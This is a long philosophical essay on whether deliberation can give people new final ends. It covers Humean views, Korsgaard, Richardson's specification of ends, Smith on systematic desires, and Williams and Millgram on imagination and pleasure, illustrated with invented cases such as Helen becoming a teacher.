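R. Jay Wallace (1990), in *How to Argue about Practical Reason*, called the general Humean principle "desire-out, desire-in". On this principle, any desire that reasoning produces traces back to an earlier desire that went into the reasoning. The principle goes beyond the Humean theory of motivation, which requires only that a desire be present when someone acts, whatever its origin.

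The principle is ambiguous about the role of the earlier desire. Consider a man who reads an argument against battery farming because he enjoys catching philosophers in mistakes. He finds none, and ends up wanting hens to have better lives. His reasoning did start from a desire, since he would not have read the argument if he didn't enjoy catching mistakes. But his new desire does not serve that earlier one, and would not lapse if he lost it. If the principle requires only that some desire start the reasoning, it is compatible with new final ends. It counts against them only if it requires the new desire to get its content from an old one, as a wish to go to the shop gets its content from a wish for gin.

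A Humean will say that the man's new desire must have come from something he already cared about, either suffering or being consistent. The Humean may be right, but needs evidence of that earlier desire other than the fact that the argument gave him the new one.

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), explains why that fact is not enough evidence. Suppose a woman of thirty starts doing exercises because she learns that she will otherwise have constant back pain at sixty. Since she acted in order to avoid the pain, we can say that she wanted to avoid it. But this may only mean that the prospect of pain moved her. It does not show that an earlier desire made it do so. She may have come to want to avoid the pain *because* she saw that it was a reason to exercise. Nagel calls such desires motivated. Tubert uses the same word for desires that rest on other desires through reasoning,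 but Nagel allows a motivated desire to rest on the recognition of a reason.

Humeans can reply by imagining another woman who learns the same facts and is unmoved. Something about the two women must differ, and Humeans can call that difference a desire. If the first woman had long wanted a comfortable old age, they are right about her. But the difference may be only that she can respond to facts about her future and the other woman can't. She could have this ability without already having the motive, just as a person with a sense of humour can find a new joke funny without having found it funny before hearing it. Calling the ability a desire makes the principle true but empty.

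The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a subtler argument for the Humean side. Rational people respond voluntarily to the reasons they act on, but nobody can desire things at will. So if recognising a reason simply caused a desire in the woman, she would not acquire the desire voluntarily, and her exercising would not be a voluntary response to the reason. The natural answer is that responding to reasons need not be voluntary at every point. People can't form beliefs at will either, but nobody concludes that they aren't responding to evidence when they form them.

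Nagel's reply therefore blocks the inference from "she wanted to avoid the pain" to "she already wanted to avoid it". It does not show that anyone's desire arose from recognising a reason, because the woman who exercises would behave the same way if she had always had a general wish not to suffer.

### Korsgaard on what reason requires

It may be more useful to ask whether the woman who shrugs has made a mistake. Christine Korsgaard's reply to Hume and Williams, *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986), bears on this question. She separates two doubts about pure practical reason, which is reasoning about what to do that does not depend on the reasoner's desires. The doubt about content is that such reasoning provides no guidance, and the doubt about motivation is that it could not move anyone. She argues that the doubt about motivation always depends on the doubt about content.

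Phan describes a man who wants to stay dry, believes that he will if he gets under a shelter, and has nothing against doing so, yet is not moved to. We call him irrational and still hold that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. If reason also requires people to care about their own futures, then the woman who shrugs is irrational in the same way, and her indifference is no evidence that reason cannot move people to care. If reason doesn't require this, she has made no mistake, but we can say so only after settling what reason requires.

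On this view, philosophers who say that reason cannot give people new final ends have usually assumed it at the outset. Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the view that people's choice of means can be more or less rational but their ends cannot. Anyone who accepts this will naturally conclude that reasoning cannot show someone that they ought to have a different final end. But their conclusion comes from a view of what reason requires, not from knowledge of what moves people.

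Korsgaard's point counts against step 6 of Williams's argument if he means that deliberation must start from one's desires. If there is some principle that every rational person would be moved by, then everyone can deliberate from their capacity to be moved by it. According to Finlay, Williams wrote that he had "no basic disagreement" with Korsgaard's paper on this point. Korsgaard herself says that whatever makes people capable of being moved by pure practical reason would be part of their S. This is why Williams can treat a successful Kantian theory as a limiting case of internalism.

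Given this agreement, Williams can no longer use his argument to show that someone who cares for nobody has no reason to be kind. That now depends on whether a rational principle requires kindness, and Korsgaard has to supply the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people are rational only if they are consistently moved by general principles that express their conception of who they are. Allan Gibbard objected that a Caligula who aimed to cause as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. If Gibbard is right, consistency is not enough to lead everyone to morality. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, a paper about the goals of very intelligent machines, mentions his objection in calling Korsgaard's view highly controversial.

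Even so, the agreement between Williams and Korsgaard shows that an internalist need not accept the Humean principle. An internalist can hold that a person's capacity for reasoning, without depending on any particular desire, might lead them to an end that none of their earlier desires supported.

### Hume's dilemma

There is a simple argument that no one could learn or reason their way to a new final end. If someone changes a final end for a reason, they must have judged the old end by some standard and found that it fell short. But then, the argument goes, meeting that standard was their real final end all along, and the end they gave up was only a means to it. If they had no such standard, they changed their end arbitrarily, not by learning or reasoning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma because it motivates Hume's view that beliefs cannot change people's goals without some further goal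 in the background.

His example is Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who comes to value warm company over money. If Scrooge changed because he saw that money was not making him happy, then he seems to have wanted happiness all along and been mistaken about how to get it. If he had no such reason, he simply swapped one end for another.

Phan's example of the man in the rain suggests that the standard by which people judge an end need not itself be one of their ends. The man wants to stay dry but does not get under the shelter, which violates the standard that people should take the means to their ends. Suppose we make this standard one of his ends, so that he also wants to take the means to whatever he wants. Getting under the shelter would now serve both desires, but the added desire will not get him there, because he is not moved to take the means to what he wants. At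 some point he has to *follow* the standard, not just want to follow it. Humeans, like everyone else, need people to follow this standard, so they cannot say that every standard of reasoning is an end.

Belief provides a second example. Brunero quotes David Velleman's remark that truth, the standard by which people correct their beliefs, "need not be an aim on the part of the believer". Someone may badly want not to know how a film ends. If a reliable friend blurts out that it ends tragically, they have a reason to believe it, and probably will, even though the belief serves none of their aims and frustrates one.

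We can usually tell a standard from an end by asking what a person would do for its sake. A woman who has promised to spend Sunday with her mother and also planned to spend it sailing will give up one of them when she notices the clash, because she follows a standard of consistency. If consistency were one of her final ends, she would also have some reason to take a pill that removed half her desires, since people with fewer desires have fewer conflicts. Most people would see no reason at all to take it.

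A Humean could accept all this and make the narrower claim that the standards in these examples don't determine which final ends anyone should have. Consistency requires the woman to give up one of her two plans for Sunday, but which one depends on how much she cares about her mother and about sailing. A standard by which Scrooge could judge company a better end than money would need more content, and the more content a standard has, the more it looks like an end. Petersen thinks that the overall coherence of a person's beliefs and goals is a standard with enough content to guide reasoning, but too formal to be a goal. If he is right, people can change their final ends for a reason without relying on another final end. The examples so far show that a standard need not be an end, but they don't show that people can use such a standard to choose between ends.

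The claim that Scrooge wanted happiness all along is also somewhat empty. Petersen cites Aristotle's complaint that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until someone says what happiness is. If "happiness" covers whatever Scrooge ends up valuing, he could not have worked out beforehand, from his wish for it, that he should prefer a dinner with his nephew to an evening with his accounts. His new end may then rank his options in a way that no earlier end did, which is one of the three marks of a new final end. A Humean is right that something in Scrooge's S connects the miser to the man he became, but this does not show that he already had the end.

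A change of ends made without any standard is arbitrary in the sense that the person has no reason for the new end, but Hume thought this was true of every final end. In a passage that Cohon quotes, he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says that he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. When asked why he hates pain, he can give no answer. If this does not make his hatred of pain whimsical, then an end acquired at fifty without a reason need not be whimsical either. But the dilemma does show that the person has not reached such an end by deliberating. The change is a conversion, and by Williams's test the person had no reason to pursue the end before it happened.

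People rationally acquire some beliefs without deriving them from earlier ones. Someone who sees red has a reason to believe that they are seeing red, whatever else they believe. If something similar could happen with ends, a person might acquire a new end for a good reason without having judged their old ends by any standard. Nagel claims that people can come to want something by recognising a reason for it, which would be an example. Julia Markovits, whose argument Brunero discusses, accepts the point about belief but denies that it has a practical counterpart. A counterpart would have to involve ends that are uncontroversial and that people hardly ever adopt by mistake, so that nobody had to justify caring about them, and she thinks there are none.

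This may ask too much of the counterpart. People sometimes mistake what they see, but their eyesight still gives them reasons for belief. If recognising a reason worked similarly, it could be fallible too. But someone who doubts what they saw can look again or ask another person. Defenders of Nagel's view would need to say what the equivalent check is for someone who doubts that a new end is worth having.

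## New ends reached by making vague ends specific and coherent

Petersen proposes the coherence of a person's beliefs and goals as the standard for choosing between ends. Other philosophers had already described how deliberation might use this standard. They start from the fact that many ends are too vague to act on. A man who wants to be a good father has to work out what that involves before he can look for means to it, and he may end up wanting something he has never wanted before.

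### Deliberation that does more than find means

Williams's examples of deliberation go beyond finding means. In *Internal and external reasons* he mentions working out how to satisfy several desires by taking them in order, as someone who wants both to travel and to raise a family might do. He adds that we can decide which of two conflicting desires matters more without assuming that both would provide some amount of a single thing, such as pleasure. His example of finding a "constitutive solution" is working out what would make for an entertaining evening.

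Ordering and weighing work with ends that a person already has. A constitutive solution adds to those ends, because a person can want entertainment without having any particular evening in mind. This kind of reasoning is called specification, and people can also apply it to much larger ends.

Williams credits the philosopher Aurel Kolnai with the point that discovering a means to an end is not in itself practical reasoning. Someone who learns that a drug relieves pain has learned a fact about the drug. If it would also make her too drowsy to drive her children to school, she has something to deliberate about, and she has to think about her ends. The title of Kolnai's paper, *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), contradicts Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends.

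In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980, first published in the 1970s), Wiggins reads Aristotle more generously. Aristotle says we deliberate about "what is toward the end", and Wiggins thinks this phrase covers both causes and constituents of the end. A cloak is a cause in this sense, since it is a way of keeping covered in the cold. A constituent is something whose existence already counts as achieving the end or part of it. On this reading, Aristotle thought that finding and specifying the end was partly an intellectual problem. He also thought that we wish for what is good because we think it good, rather than the other way round. If he was right, a person can make a mistake in specifying an end.

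The American philosopher Henry Richardson developed these suggestions into a theory, first in a dissertation and then in the book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. The book's chapter *Specifying ends* (Richardson 1994) presents specification as an alternative both to finding means and to deducing what to do from a rule. Richardson argues that the ends people start with need not be "absolute", that is, they need not apply strictly to every possible act. For example, a woman who wants to be honest has not committed herself to telling every truth on every occasion. If she decides that honesty allows her to keep quiet about a surprise party, she has made her end more specific without violating it.

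A person could make a vague end more definite in many ways, some of them merely convenient. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson asks how anyone can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. He answers that one should choose the specification that makes all of one's ends fit together best. Trained perception helps a person notice which of their ends a situation affects.

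### From a good life to teaching

Richardson (1994) defines an ultimate end as one that people value solely for its own sake. Some readers may doubt that ordinary people deliberate about anything so grand, and he answers this doubt in *Ultimate ends* with long fictional examples. A shorter example is enough to show the steps.

Helen is thirty and works for an insurance company. She wants a good life and suspects she doesn't have one. She could stay in her job, train as an actuary or look for something else, but her wish for a good life doesn't yet favour any of these, because people live well in all sorts of jobs.

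She first tries the idea that a good life is a comfortable one. This would favour staying in her job, which is secure and well paid. But she has been comfortable for six years and dreads every Monday, so she concludes that comfort is not enough. She asks herself what she would most regret missing, and decides that her life should include useful work, time with her family, and music.

"Useful work" is still vague, since insurance is useful too. Helen remembers that she spent her best hours last year explaining probability to trainees. Perhaps she wants work that helps other people understand something. She compares this with her other ends. She loves mathematics and hardly uses it. Her father is ill and she wants to live near him, which rules out a research post two hundred miles away, but nearby schools need mathematics teachers.

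That last point is a fact about her town, and if it were false she would have to specify her end differently. Petersen notes that people's goals, in turn, help them decide which of countless truths to look for. Helen, for example, had no interest until now in how long it takes to train as a teacher.

One of her ends conflicts with teaching, because she sings in a choir two evenings a week and teachers spend many of their evenings marking. She could weigh the choir against teaching, but she can also specify what she wants from the choir. If she wants to sing with other people, and not with these people in particular, a school choir would do. She decides that it would, and applies to train as a teacher.

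The words "a good life" don't exclude a life spent betting on horses. Helen never considers such a life because it would fit with almost nothing else she cares about. Fit can therefore exclude a great deal, but it may not leave only one option, since nursing might have suited her just as well. The standard of coherence is also rather vague. Petersen quotes Elijah Millgram's remark that coherence is a vague concept that we should expect to have to specify.

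Another danger is that minor changes in circumstances can radically change what is most coherent, according to the dissertation *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification (2001)*. If Helen's employer offered her a slightly better job each spring, the best fit among her ends might change each spring too, and she would never finish training for anything. So a standard of fit needs to give some weight to the ends a person has already settled on.

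The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have had a more basic objection. He held that people can choose rationally between different ends only if they can measure them on a common scale, and Helen has no scale for comparing her father with a choir. According to Garver's review of Richardson's book, Richardson replies that Sidgwick confuses how general a judgement is with how much authority it has. Some of our firmest judgements are concrete. Helen is surer that her afternoon with the trainees was well spent than she is of any theory of the good life, and she can reasonably test such a theory against that judgement. This seems right about Helen, though it doesn't settle what she should do when two equally firm judgements conflict. Richardson relies on the deliberator, rather than an ultimate principle, to determine when the argument is over.

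### Whether teaching is a new final end for Helen

Suppose that before she deliberated, Helen enjoyed explaining probability when it came up but had no wish to teach. Her new end then passes the first part of the test for a new final end, which is that it was not already in her motivational set (S).

The second part of the test is whether the new end would survive the loss of the end from which she reached it, and the result depends on how we describe that earlier end. If it was a good life, meaning whatever life is worth living, we can hardly apply the test, because it is hard to imagine her losing that end and still caring much about anything else. But suppose she started from a wish to be useful. After ten years she might decide that her pupils forget everything and that she has been no use to anyone. If she then left for a job in which she could do more good, teaching was only ever a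 way of being useful. If she stayed because she loved the moment when a child sees why a method works, teaching had become a final end. But that change may be due more to ten years of teaching than to the reasoning that made her a teacher.

The description also affects the third part, which is whether the new end ranks her options in a way no earlier end did. "A good life" did not rank teaching above insurance, so on that description the ranking is new. If she wanted from the start to explain mathematics for a living without moving away from her father, she already had the ranking and only had to find a job that matched it.

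Fit makes this part of the test harder to apply. If Helen's earlier ends jointly settled that she should teach, her deliberation only worked out a ranking they already implied. If they didn't, her choice depended on something other than fit. Richardson could accept that her earlier ends settled it and still call the end new, because none of them ranked her options this way on its own. Wanting to teach may also settle choices between options that her earlier ends together ranked equally, such as whether to spend a free afternoon on a better way to explain fractions.

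The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Garver quotes, denies that everything people choose as part of a good life is merely a constitutive end, like a jazz club chosen for an entertaining evening. Someone who went to the club only to be entertained would have no reason to stay if the band were dull. Taylor agrees with Aristotle that a good life should include some contemplation, some politics and a well-run household. But he says that contemplation doesn't get its value from belonging to such a life. It would be truer to say that the life is good partly because it includes contemplation. Helen could say the same of teaching, in which case she would value it for its own sake, even though she found it by asking what a good life would be.

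Garver gives two other examples of people who revise their ends. In one, someone begins by wanting their country to be secure and comes to value courageous deeds for their own sake. The new end could outlast the threat to the country, so it seems to pass the second part of the test. In the other, someone wants to be a doctor, but as they learn more about medicine, law school appeals to them more. This is harder to count as specification, because practising law is not a way of being a doctor. To count it, we have to suppose that the person also wanted something vaguer, such as a worthwhile career, and we have to be careful not to invent this wish just to make the change look like reasoning.

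### Smith on adding a general desire

Helen reasoned from a vague end to a definite one, but Michael Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995) describes reasoning from specific desires to a general one. Smith accepts most of Williams's account of deliberation but thinks it leaves out an important part, in which people try to find out whether their desires are systematically justifiable, meaning that they fit into a coherent and unified whole. In a passage that Overton (1996) quotes, Smith says we can ask whether our desires would be easier to justify if we added a more general one that in turn justified them. If they would, he thinks the new set is rationally preferable to the old.

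Suppose Helen likes explaining probability to trainees, helping her nephew with his homework, and rewriting the choir's rota so that everyone can follow it. She has never connected these activities. She might now add a general desire that people should understand the things that affect them, which would make sense of all three. This desire could also lead her to do something that her original three interests would not, such as complaining about a confusing tax form that she understands.

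This general desire does better on the test than her wish to teach. It is new, provided it didn't already underlie the three specific desires. It could survive the loss of any or all of them, and she can use it to rank options they didn't cover. Smith says that "systematic reasoning creates new underived desires and destroys old", where an "underived" desire is one that a person does not have for the sake of another. So if reason requires people to unify their desires, deliberation can produce new final ends.

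### Whether reason requires unity

Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, a prize-winning student essay, argues that reason doesn't require this. He imagines someone who likes greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas. If this person likes them for being furry and licking people, they can conclude that they will like all dogs, but this only applies a preference they already had. If they instead like greyhounds for their strength, poodles for their elegance, and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse, a general love of dogs would be new, because it would extend to Scottish terriers, which may have none of these attractions. Hills accepts that a rational person may generalise in this way, but he sees no mistake in declining to.

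He compares this to Europeans who had seen only white swans, and says that reason did not require them to conclude that all swans were white. The comparison is weaker than he thinks, because someone who had seen thousands of white swans and had no expectation about the color of the next one would be reasoning badly. A better argument is that there was a fact about swans for the Europeans to get right. Smith (2024) grants in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that intrinsic desires, desires for things for their own sake, are neither true nor false. We may prefer a unified theory because we think it more likely to be true, but this gives us no reason to prefer unified desires.

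Hills argues against a claim Smith might make, that coherence at least rules out conflict between desires. Suppose a man has five dollars and wants to give five dollars each to the Red Cross and the March of Dimes. He can't do both, but he would be no better for losing one of the desires. There may be nothing wrong with either of two conflicting desires, even though at least one of two contradictory beliefs must be false.

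Overton asks why he should care about unifying all his desires. This question doesn't refute Smith, because people can break a standard of reasoning, such as taking the means to their ends, without caring about it. But someone who never took the means to their ends would hardly be pursuing ends at all, while someone with unconnected enthusiasms can still pursue each of them. Overton also argues that reason may not require anyone to move to a more unified set of desires, and that many other sets might serve as well.

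Smith still thinks that reason puts pressure on people to unify their desires, but he now claims only that this pressure applies to *some* intrinsic desires. He observes that people revise their basic moral principles by reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree. They aim at generality, coherence and unity, and Smith thinks the desires that go with those judgements must be subject to the same requirements.

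This makes his proposal more plausible and less ambitious. Someone who likes dogs but not pigs has nothing to explain, but someone who wants dogs not to suffer *because suffering is bad* has to explain why they don't mind what happens to pigs, since that reason applies to pigs too. However, Hills could say that this person already had a general concern about suffering and had failed to apply it. So the demand for unity seems strongest where the general concern is not entirely new. Where it would be new, as with the dogs in the purse and on the racetrack, wanting unity looks more like a taste that some people have and others lack.

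Williams may need only that reason permits a person to generalise, since a deliberative route can be sound even if reason does not require the person to take it. But then the greyhound lover has a reason to befriend a Scottish terrier, even though they could decline to generalise without making a mistake. An internalist can accept this odd result or insist that a route is sound only if it would be a mistake to refuse any of its steps. Under this stricter rule, Helen would also have no reason to train as a teacher if nursing fitted her ends equally well.

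Smith originally hoped for much more from coherence. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith (2004) explains that he thought people's idealised desires could justify their actions only if everyone's would converge, since otherwise they would be too arbitrary. He now says his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. One ends up with utilitarian desires and the other with contractualist ones, and coherence alone cannot show which has gone wrong. Smith now looks for shared desires in what it takes to be an ideal agent, and says that even a Humean can accept unity and coherence as standards.

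### Whether specification only uncovers what a person wanted

A Humean can reply that Helen's deliberation uncovered a desire she already had. Fehige's definition of desire supports this reply. Roughly, something is dear to a person if fully picturing it would please them. His example is a plumber whose children are dear to him even while he is thinking only about a dripping tap. On this definition, Helen wanted to teach before the idea occurred to her, provided that fully picturing it would have pleased her.

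At the start, a vivid picture of thirty bored fourteen-year-olds might not have appealed to Helen. Perhaps it appealed to her only after she had decided that comfort wasn't enough and had seen why she enjoyed the trainees. In that case her reasoning did more than uncover a desire. Fehige himself also says that how plausible it is to deny that ends can be rational depends on how much we include in the notion of an end. If we say that a person already desires whatever would please them after they had reasoned about it, then by definition reasoning never adds a desire.

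The Humean might instead say that specifying an end only picks out one of the things that would satisfy it. To want a good life is to want one of the many lives that would be good, just as to want a drink is to want tea, coffee or something else, and choosing tea doesn't give anyone a new final end. This is probably right about the entertaining evening. We can test whether it is right about Helen by asking whether she would accept a substitute, as someone who only wanted a drink would take coffee if the tea had run out. If she would just as happily move to a nursing job that promised an equally good life, the Humean is right about her too. But if she would feel that she had given up something nursing could not replace, teaching has come to matter to her in its own right.

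Specificationists reply that both of these Humean accounts need a clear line between the end and the means, and that there is none. On Petersen's account, working out what one's final ends really are is not sharply distinct from finding specific means to a fixed, vaguer end. Even "paperclip" is vague when someone has to decide what counts as one. We can say that Helen always wanted a good life and found a way to have it, or that she found out what her final end was, and her thoughts and actions need not show which description is correct.

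This prevents the Humean from claiming that the old end was the only real one, and specificationists from claiming that the new end is definitely new. Richardson expects his opponents to call the conclusion that we deliberate about ends "a purely verbal victory", and says that he still has to show that such deliberation can be rational. Whether it can be depends more on whether Helen could have specified her end badly than on whether we call teaching an end or a means. She could have done so by forgetting her father, or by settling for comfort after six years of evidence that it was not enough.

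Both count as mistakes by the standard of other things Helen cares about or has noticed, which is what we should expect, since Richardson accepts a form of internalism. He admits that the deliberators in his examples begin with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, and that this raises a suspicion of circularity. Someone who began with very different commitments and looked for fit just as carefully might arrive at an end that Helen would find repellent.

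## New ends reached through imagination and experience

Helen needed more than the words "a good life" to reason her way to teaching. She also relied on the hours she had spent with her trainees, which she had enjoyed more than the rest of her job, and on how she imagined life in a school. She did not infer her enjoyment from her ends, and imagining a classroom is not an inference either, but both helped change what she wanted. If changes like these count as deliberation, internalists can say that people have many more reasons than one would expect from their present desires.

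### What Williams lets imagination do

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams describes two ways reflection can remove something from a person's motivational set (S). The person may discover that a belief is false or, more subtly, realize that they wanted something only because they had not imagined well enough what it would be like. For example, a couple who long to run a guesthouse on a remote island may have all their facts right, including the length of the winter and the number of ferries. Then one of them pictures a February there, with no guests and nobody else to talk to, and no longer wants to go.

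Imagination can also add desires, and Williams says people may use it on their own or with encouragement from others. He accepts that this makes the limits of deliberation unclear, since there is no fixed boundary between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. He thinks this is a problem only for externalists. For an internalist, it means that "A has a reason to do this" is as vague as "A could decide to do this by deliberating", and a vague term can still have clear cases. But externalists, as Williams reads them, call anyone who ignores an external reason irrational, so they have to say what rationality requires.

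The vagueness of deliberation causes more trouble for internalists than Williams admits, because they also want to say that some people *lack* reasons. For an internalist, saying that Owen Wingrave has no reason to enlist means that no deliberation would lead him to, which is hard to know if nobody can say where deliberation stops. Cohon makes this point more generally in objecting that Williams can't rule out external reasons without defining deliberation.

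Williams later withdrew part of his case against externalists. Finlay quotes him agreeing with John McDowell that it was a mistake to treat "irrational" as the crucial term. An externalist who says only that Owen is overlooking something that favours enlisting has not called him irrational, and so doesn't need to give a precise account of rationality. Williams still insisted that a claim about Owen's reasons should be specifically about Owen, and not just apply to him a general judgement about how people should behave. That demand is reasonable, but an externalist could give a precise account of rationality and still fail to meet it.

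### A man who pictures the army

Daniel is twenty-two, stacks shelves at night, and has never thought of joining the army. A school friend who has joined writes to him about it, and one night Daniel imagines getting up in the dark, carrying more than he thought he could, and sleeping in a wet field among thirty people who would notice if he were missing. By morning he wants to join.

On what we can call the discovery account, Daniel already wanted to belong to a group that depended on him, and picturing the army only made that desire vivid. On the creation account, picturing the army gave him a desire he did not have before in any form.

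Some evidence would favour one account over the other. Daniel probably wanted to belong all along if he used to love his Sunday football team and was miserable when it folded, if he would be just as happy to join a lifeboat crew, or if he loses interest on learning that the army moves recruits around so often that they hardly get to know each other. But if he has always been happiest alone and would now accept no substitute for the army, that would suggest his desire to join is new. It is also hard to believe that he had wanted to join all along if his reaction depended on which details he pictured first, so that starting with the boredom or a funeral would have made him feel only dread.

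A Humean can reply that Daniel must at least have been disposed to want to join when he pictured the army, since that is what happened. This is true, but it is consistent with the creation account. Finlay, citing Elijah Millgram, distinguishes dispositional desires from dispositions to *have* desires. A Frenchwoman can speak French even while asleep, whereas a newborn baby does not yet have that ability but could acquire it. A dispositional desire is like the sleeping woman's French, and Fehige's plumber has one when he loves his children while thinking only about a tap. On the discovery account, Daniel already had such a desire, while on the creation account he was, like the baby, only able to acquire one.

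On the discovery account, Daniel has no new final end, because what he wants was already in S. On the creation account, he may have one, though we would have to see whether it outlasted that night's mood.

On either account, Daniel may have imagined army life badly. If his picture of it comes from films, his desire may depend on a false belief, and Williams's test would remove it. His picture could also mislead him even if every detail were true, for example if it left out the months of guard duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a stricter standard from Stephen Darwall, on which a person's reasons depend on what would move them if they were vividly aware of *all* the relevant contingencies. This rules out one-sided pictures, but nobody can keep so much vividly in mind at once, and the order in which Daniel considered the contingencies might still affect what he ended up wanting.

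### How much belongs in the motivational set

A sound deliberative route has to start from S, so we need to know whether Daniel's S already contained anything that could lead him to the army. If we count every disposition to acquire a desire as part of S, his route starts from S even if the creation account is right, but so does almost any other route. The right pictures might also make Daniel want to keep bees or enter a monastery, and he would have an internal reason to do each. The requirement that reasons depend on S would then exclude very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a person's reasons depend on what they would want under certain conditions, because of what they are actually like, we can always describe this as a fact about their actual state, namely that they are such that they *would* want it.

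We could instead limit S to desires and states much like them. In that case, if the creation account is right, nothing in S led Daniel to his new desire. An internalist would have to say that his night of imagining was a conversion, and that he had no reason to join until it was over. If he had a reason all along that no route from S could reach, it would be an external reason. Williams can't comfortably say either, because he thinks imagining is part of deliberating. Finlay counts Williams's remarks on imagination among the evidence that Williams did not mean S to be this narrow.

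Other remarks by Williams provide evidence both for and against the wide view. In a passage from 2001 that Queloz quotes, he describes the relevant part of S as a disposition to see certain considerations as reasons and to act accordingly. This sounds like the wide view, but it leaves open whether Daniel had the disposition before he pictured the army. Finlay also sees a difficulty for the wide view in Williams's claim that people deliberate *from* what is in S. Daniel can reason from a wish for company but not from a mere tendency to be moved by letters.

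One way to draw the line is to count only dispositions that already show in what a person feels or chooses. Daniel's misery about his football team would count, but a mere capacity to come to love the army would not. This would stop critics from inventing hidden motives to suit their argument. Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, analyse desires as dispositions and may deny that there are two things here to separate. The larger problem is that this proposal makes S narrow again. If imagination created Daniel's desire to join the army, the proposal implies that he had no internal reason to join beforehand.

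Another way to judge whether a person deliberated is to ask how far they would have to change, but this is a poor guide, because someone can change a great deal through years of careful thought, or slightly after a blow to the head. The test would fit Anomaly's view of his second Owen, who arguably has a reason to join because he could come to respond to honour without changing much. The amount of change does matter to some extent, and Williams says that we can conceive of the routes from S "more or less ambitiously".

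The most promising approach is to leave S wide and restrict what counts as deliberating. Williams needs such a restriction anyway. He lets other people's persuasion help someone imagine, but says that externalists would not be satisfied if the family's "moving rhetoric" won Owen over. The difference between these two kinds of persuasion seems to be whether Owen's new desire responds to what army life is like. If his aunt describes army life accurately and he warms to it, his desire should survive his learning what she was trying to do, and also an equally vivid picture of what she left out. If she only made him cry about his dead ancestors, the desire might survive neither. A desire that a surgeon implanted might survive both, so we should also require that the desire came from picturing the army.

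This restriction lets imagination create new final ends without counting every change of heart as reasoning. It creates a problem for internalists, because one person may have reasons to pursue many incompatible lives, depending on which accurate pictures would move him. Williams can accept this, since he means only pro tanto reasons. The restriction is more awkward for his claims about Owen. Owen hates military life so much that probably no accurate picture would make him want it, but this is a guess about how he would respond, and his present desires don't settle it.

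### Learning what to want from pleasure

People often come to want something because they tried it and liked it more than they expected. Millgram's *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993) argues that this is a way of reasoning about ends, and begins with his acquaintance Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after plants in offices. One tree had lost almost all its leaves, and since replacing it would be expensive, she pruned it, watered it carefully, and treated it with rooting hormone. It recovered, and she found this "a big thrill". She concluded that she liked using skill and persistence to bring living things back to health, and that her next job should involve doing so.

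Michelle's new end seems to pass all three parts of the test. She took on the tree to save money, so by her own account she had no earlier wish to revive trees for its own sake. She would still want to nurse plants if replacements became cheap. And she now prefers some jobs over others that she would once have ranked equally.

Millgram explains what Michelle did by comparing pleasure to seeing. If I believe there is milk in the fridge, I expect to see it when I open the door. When I do see it, I simply find myself convinced that it is there, without inferring this from other beliefs. Similarly, someone who wants something expects it to turn out desirable, and Millgram thinks that to take pleasure in it is to judge, without inference, that it is desirable. Michelle made this judgement while working on the tree, and then generalised to other living things, much as people generalise from what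 they observe.

Millgram holds that pleasure is a feeling but not a sensation. No single sensation is common to skiing and reading poetry, and a person may enjoy something without noticing at the time. The main sign of enjoyment is that a person does the thing willingly, even when it is hard. Displeasure provides evidence in the same way. Millgram describes a dancer he calls Pat, who supported herself by waiting tables and kept losing jobs. She could not pay her rent or run errands, and it took her a long time to see what was making her miserable. Eventually she noticed that other parts of her life were going easily, and on the first day of yet another job she left before taking an order.

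Pleasure can mislead, as Millgram admits in the case of drug addicts. But a person can check it by trying the thing again, or by waiting to see whether they come to regret it. People do this all the time, and it at least partly explains how someone could check a new end they had doubts about.

Experience may also be necessary for specification. Millgram fills in Williams's example of the entertaining evening by imagining that he is wondering whether to see Mummenschanz, a theatre company he has never seen. A friend says that the performers mime inanimate objects. Millgram can't tell from this description, or from his wish for entertainment, whether the show would be entertaining. The philosopher Sarah Broadie argued that nobody can *infer* a definite end from a vague one, because the premise linking them is what is in question. Millgram replies that we can get the premise by going to the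 show or by asking someone who has been. Helen got her premise in this way, from her trainees.

### Whether Michelle only wanted pleasure

The obvious Humean reply is that Michelle wanted pleasure all along. She learned that reviving trees gives her pleasure, and took it up as a means to an end she already had. Millgram points out that Michelle says she wants to tend trees, not to get pleasure by tending them. But people can be wrong about why they want things, so her description is not enough to refute the Humean.

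Millgram also argues that the Humean mistakes the evidence for the goal. People who investigate something usually end up more convinced than they were, but their aim was to find out the truth, not to become convinced. If they wanted only conviction, they could seek out persuasive people and believe whatever they were told. Once they realised what they were doing, they would find it hard to stay convinced. Millgram thinks that people who seek pleasure without caring whether its object is worth having will similarly find their pleasures hollow.

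This is too strong as a claim about all pleasures. People enjoy riding rollercoasters even when they know they are doing it just for the thrill. Millgram discusses a similar case, the desire for chocolate cake, and answers that someone who wants the cake wants certain sensations and will judge them desirable when he has them. He admits that his account "involves some forcing" here.

His claim is more convincing about Michelle. If a colleague, out of pity, secretly swapped the dying tree for a healthy one, Michelle would be just as thrilled until she found out. But she would surely want to know, and would feel cheated when she learned of it. If she wanted only pleasure, she would have reason to mind the swap only because learning of it spoiled her fun. Her minding suggests that she cared about the tree's recovery.

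A Humean could give up the claim about pleasure and say that Michelle was always disposed to enjoy reviving things. This is surely true, but as with Daniel, a disposition to enjoy something is not yet a desire for it. The reply is more useful to subjectivists, who say that her reasons depend on what she is like. Millgram explains why people find different things pleasant by saying that different things are desirable for different people. If reviving trees is desirable for Michelle because of her temperament, then her pleasure is evidence of a fact about her as well as about trees, which a subjectivist such as Sobel could accept.

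### Millgram's argument against Williams

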